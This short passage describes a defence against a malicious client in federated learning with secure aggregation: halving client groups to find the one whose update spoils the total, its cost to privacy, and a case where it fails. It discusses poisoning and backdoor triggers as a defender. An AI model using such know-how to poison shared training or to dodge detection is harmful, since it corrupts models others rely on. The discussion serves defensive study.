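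Rejecting a bad total doesn't identify the client behind it, so one malicious client could spoil round after round. The server could split the clients in half, collect a total from each half and keep dividing the half whose total does harm. With 100 clients and one attacker, this would find the attacker in about seven splits, but the last split would show the server a single client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The search would end at an honest client if the trigger was clean.
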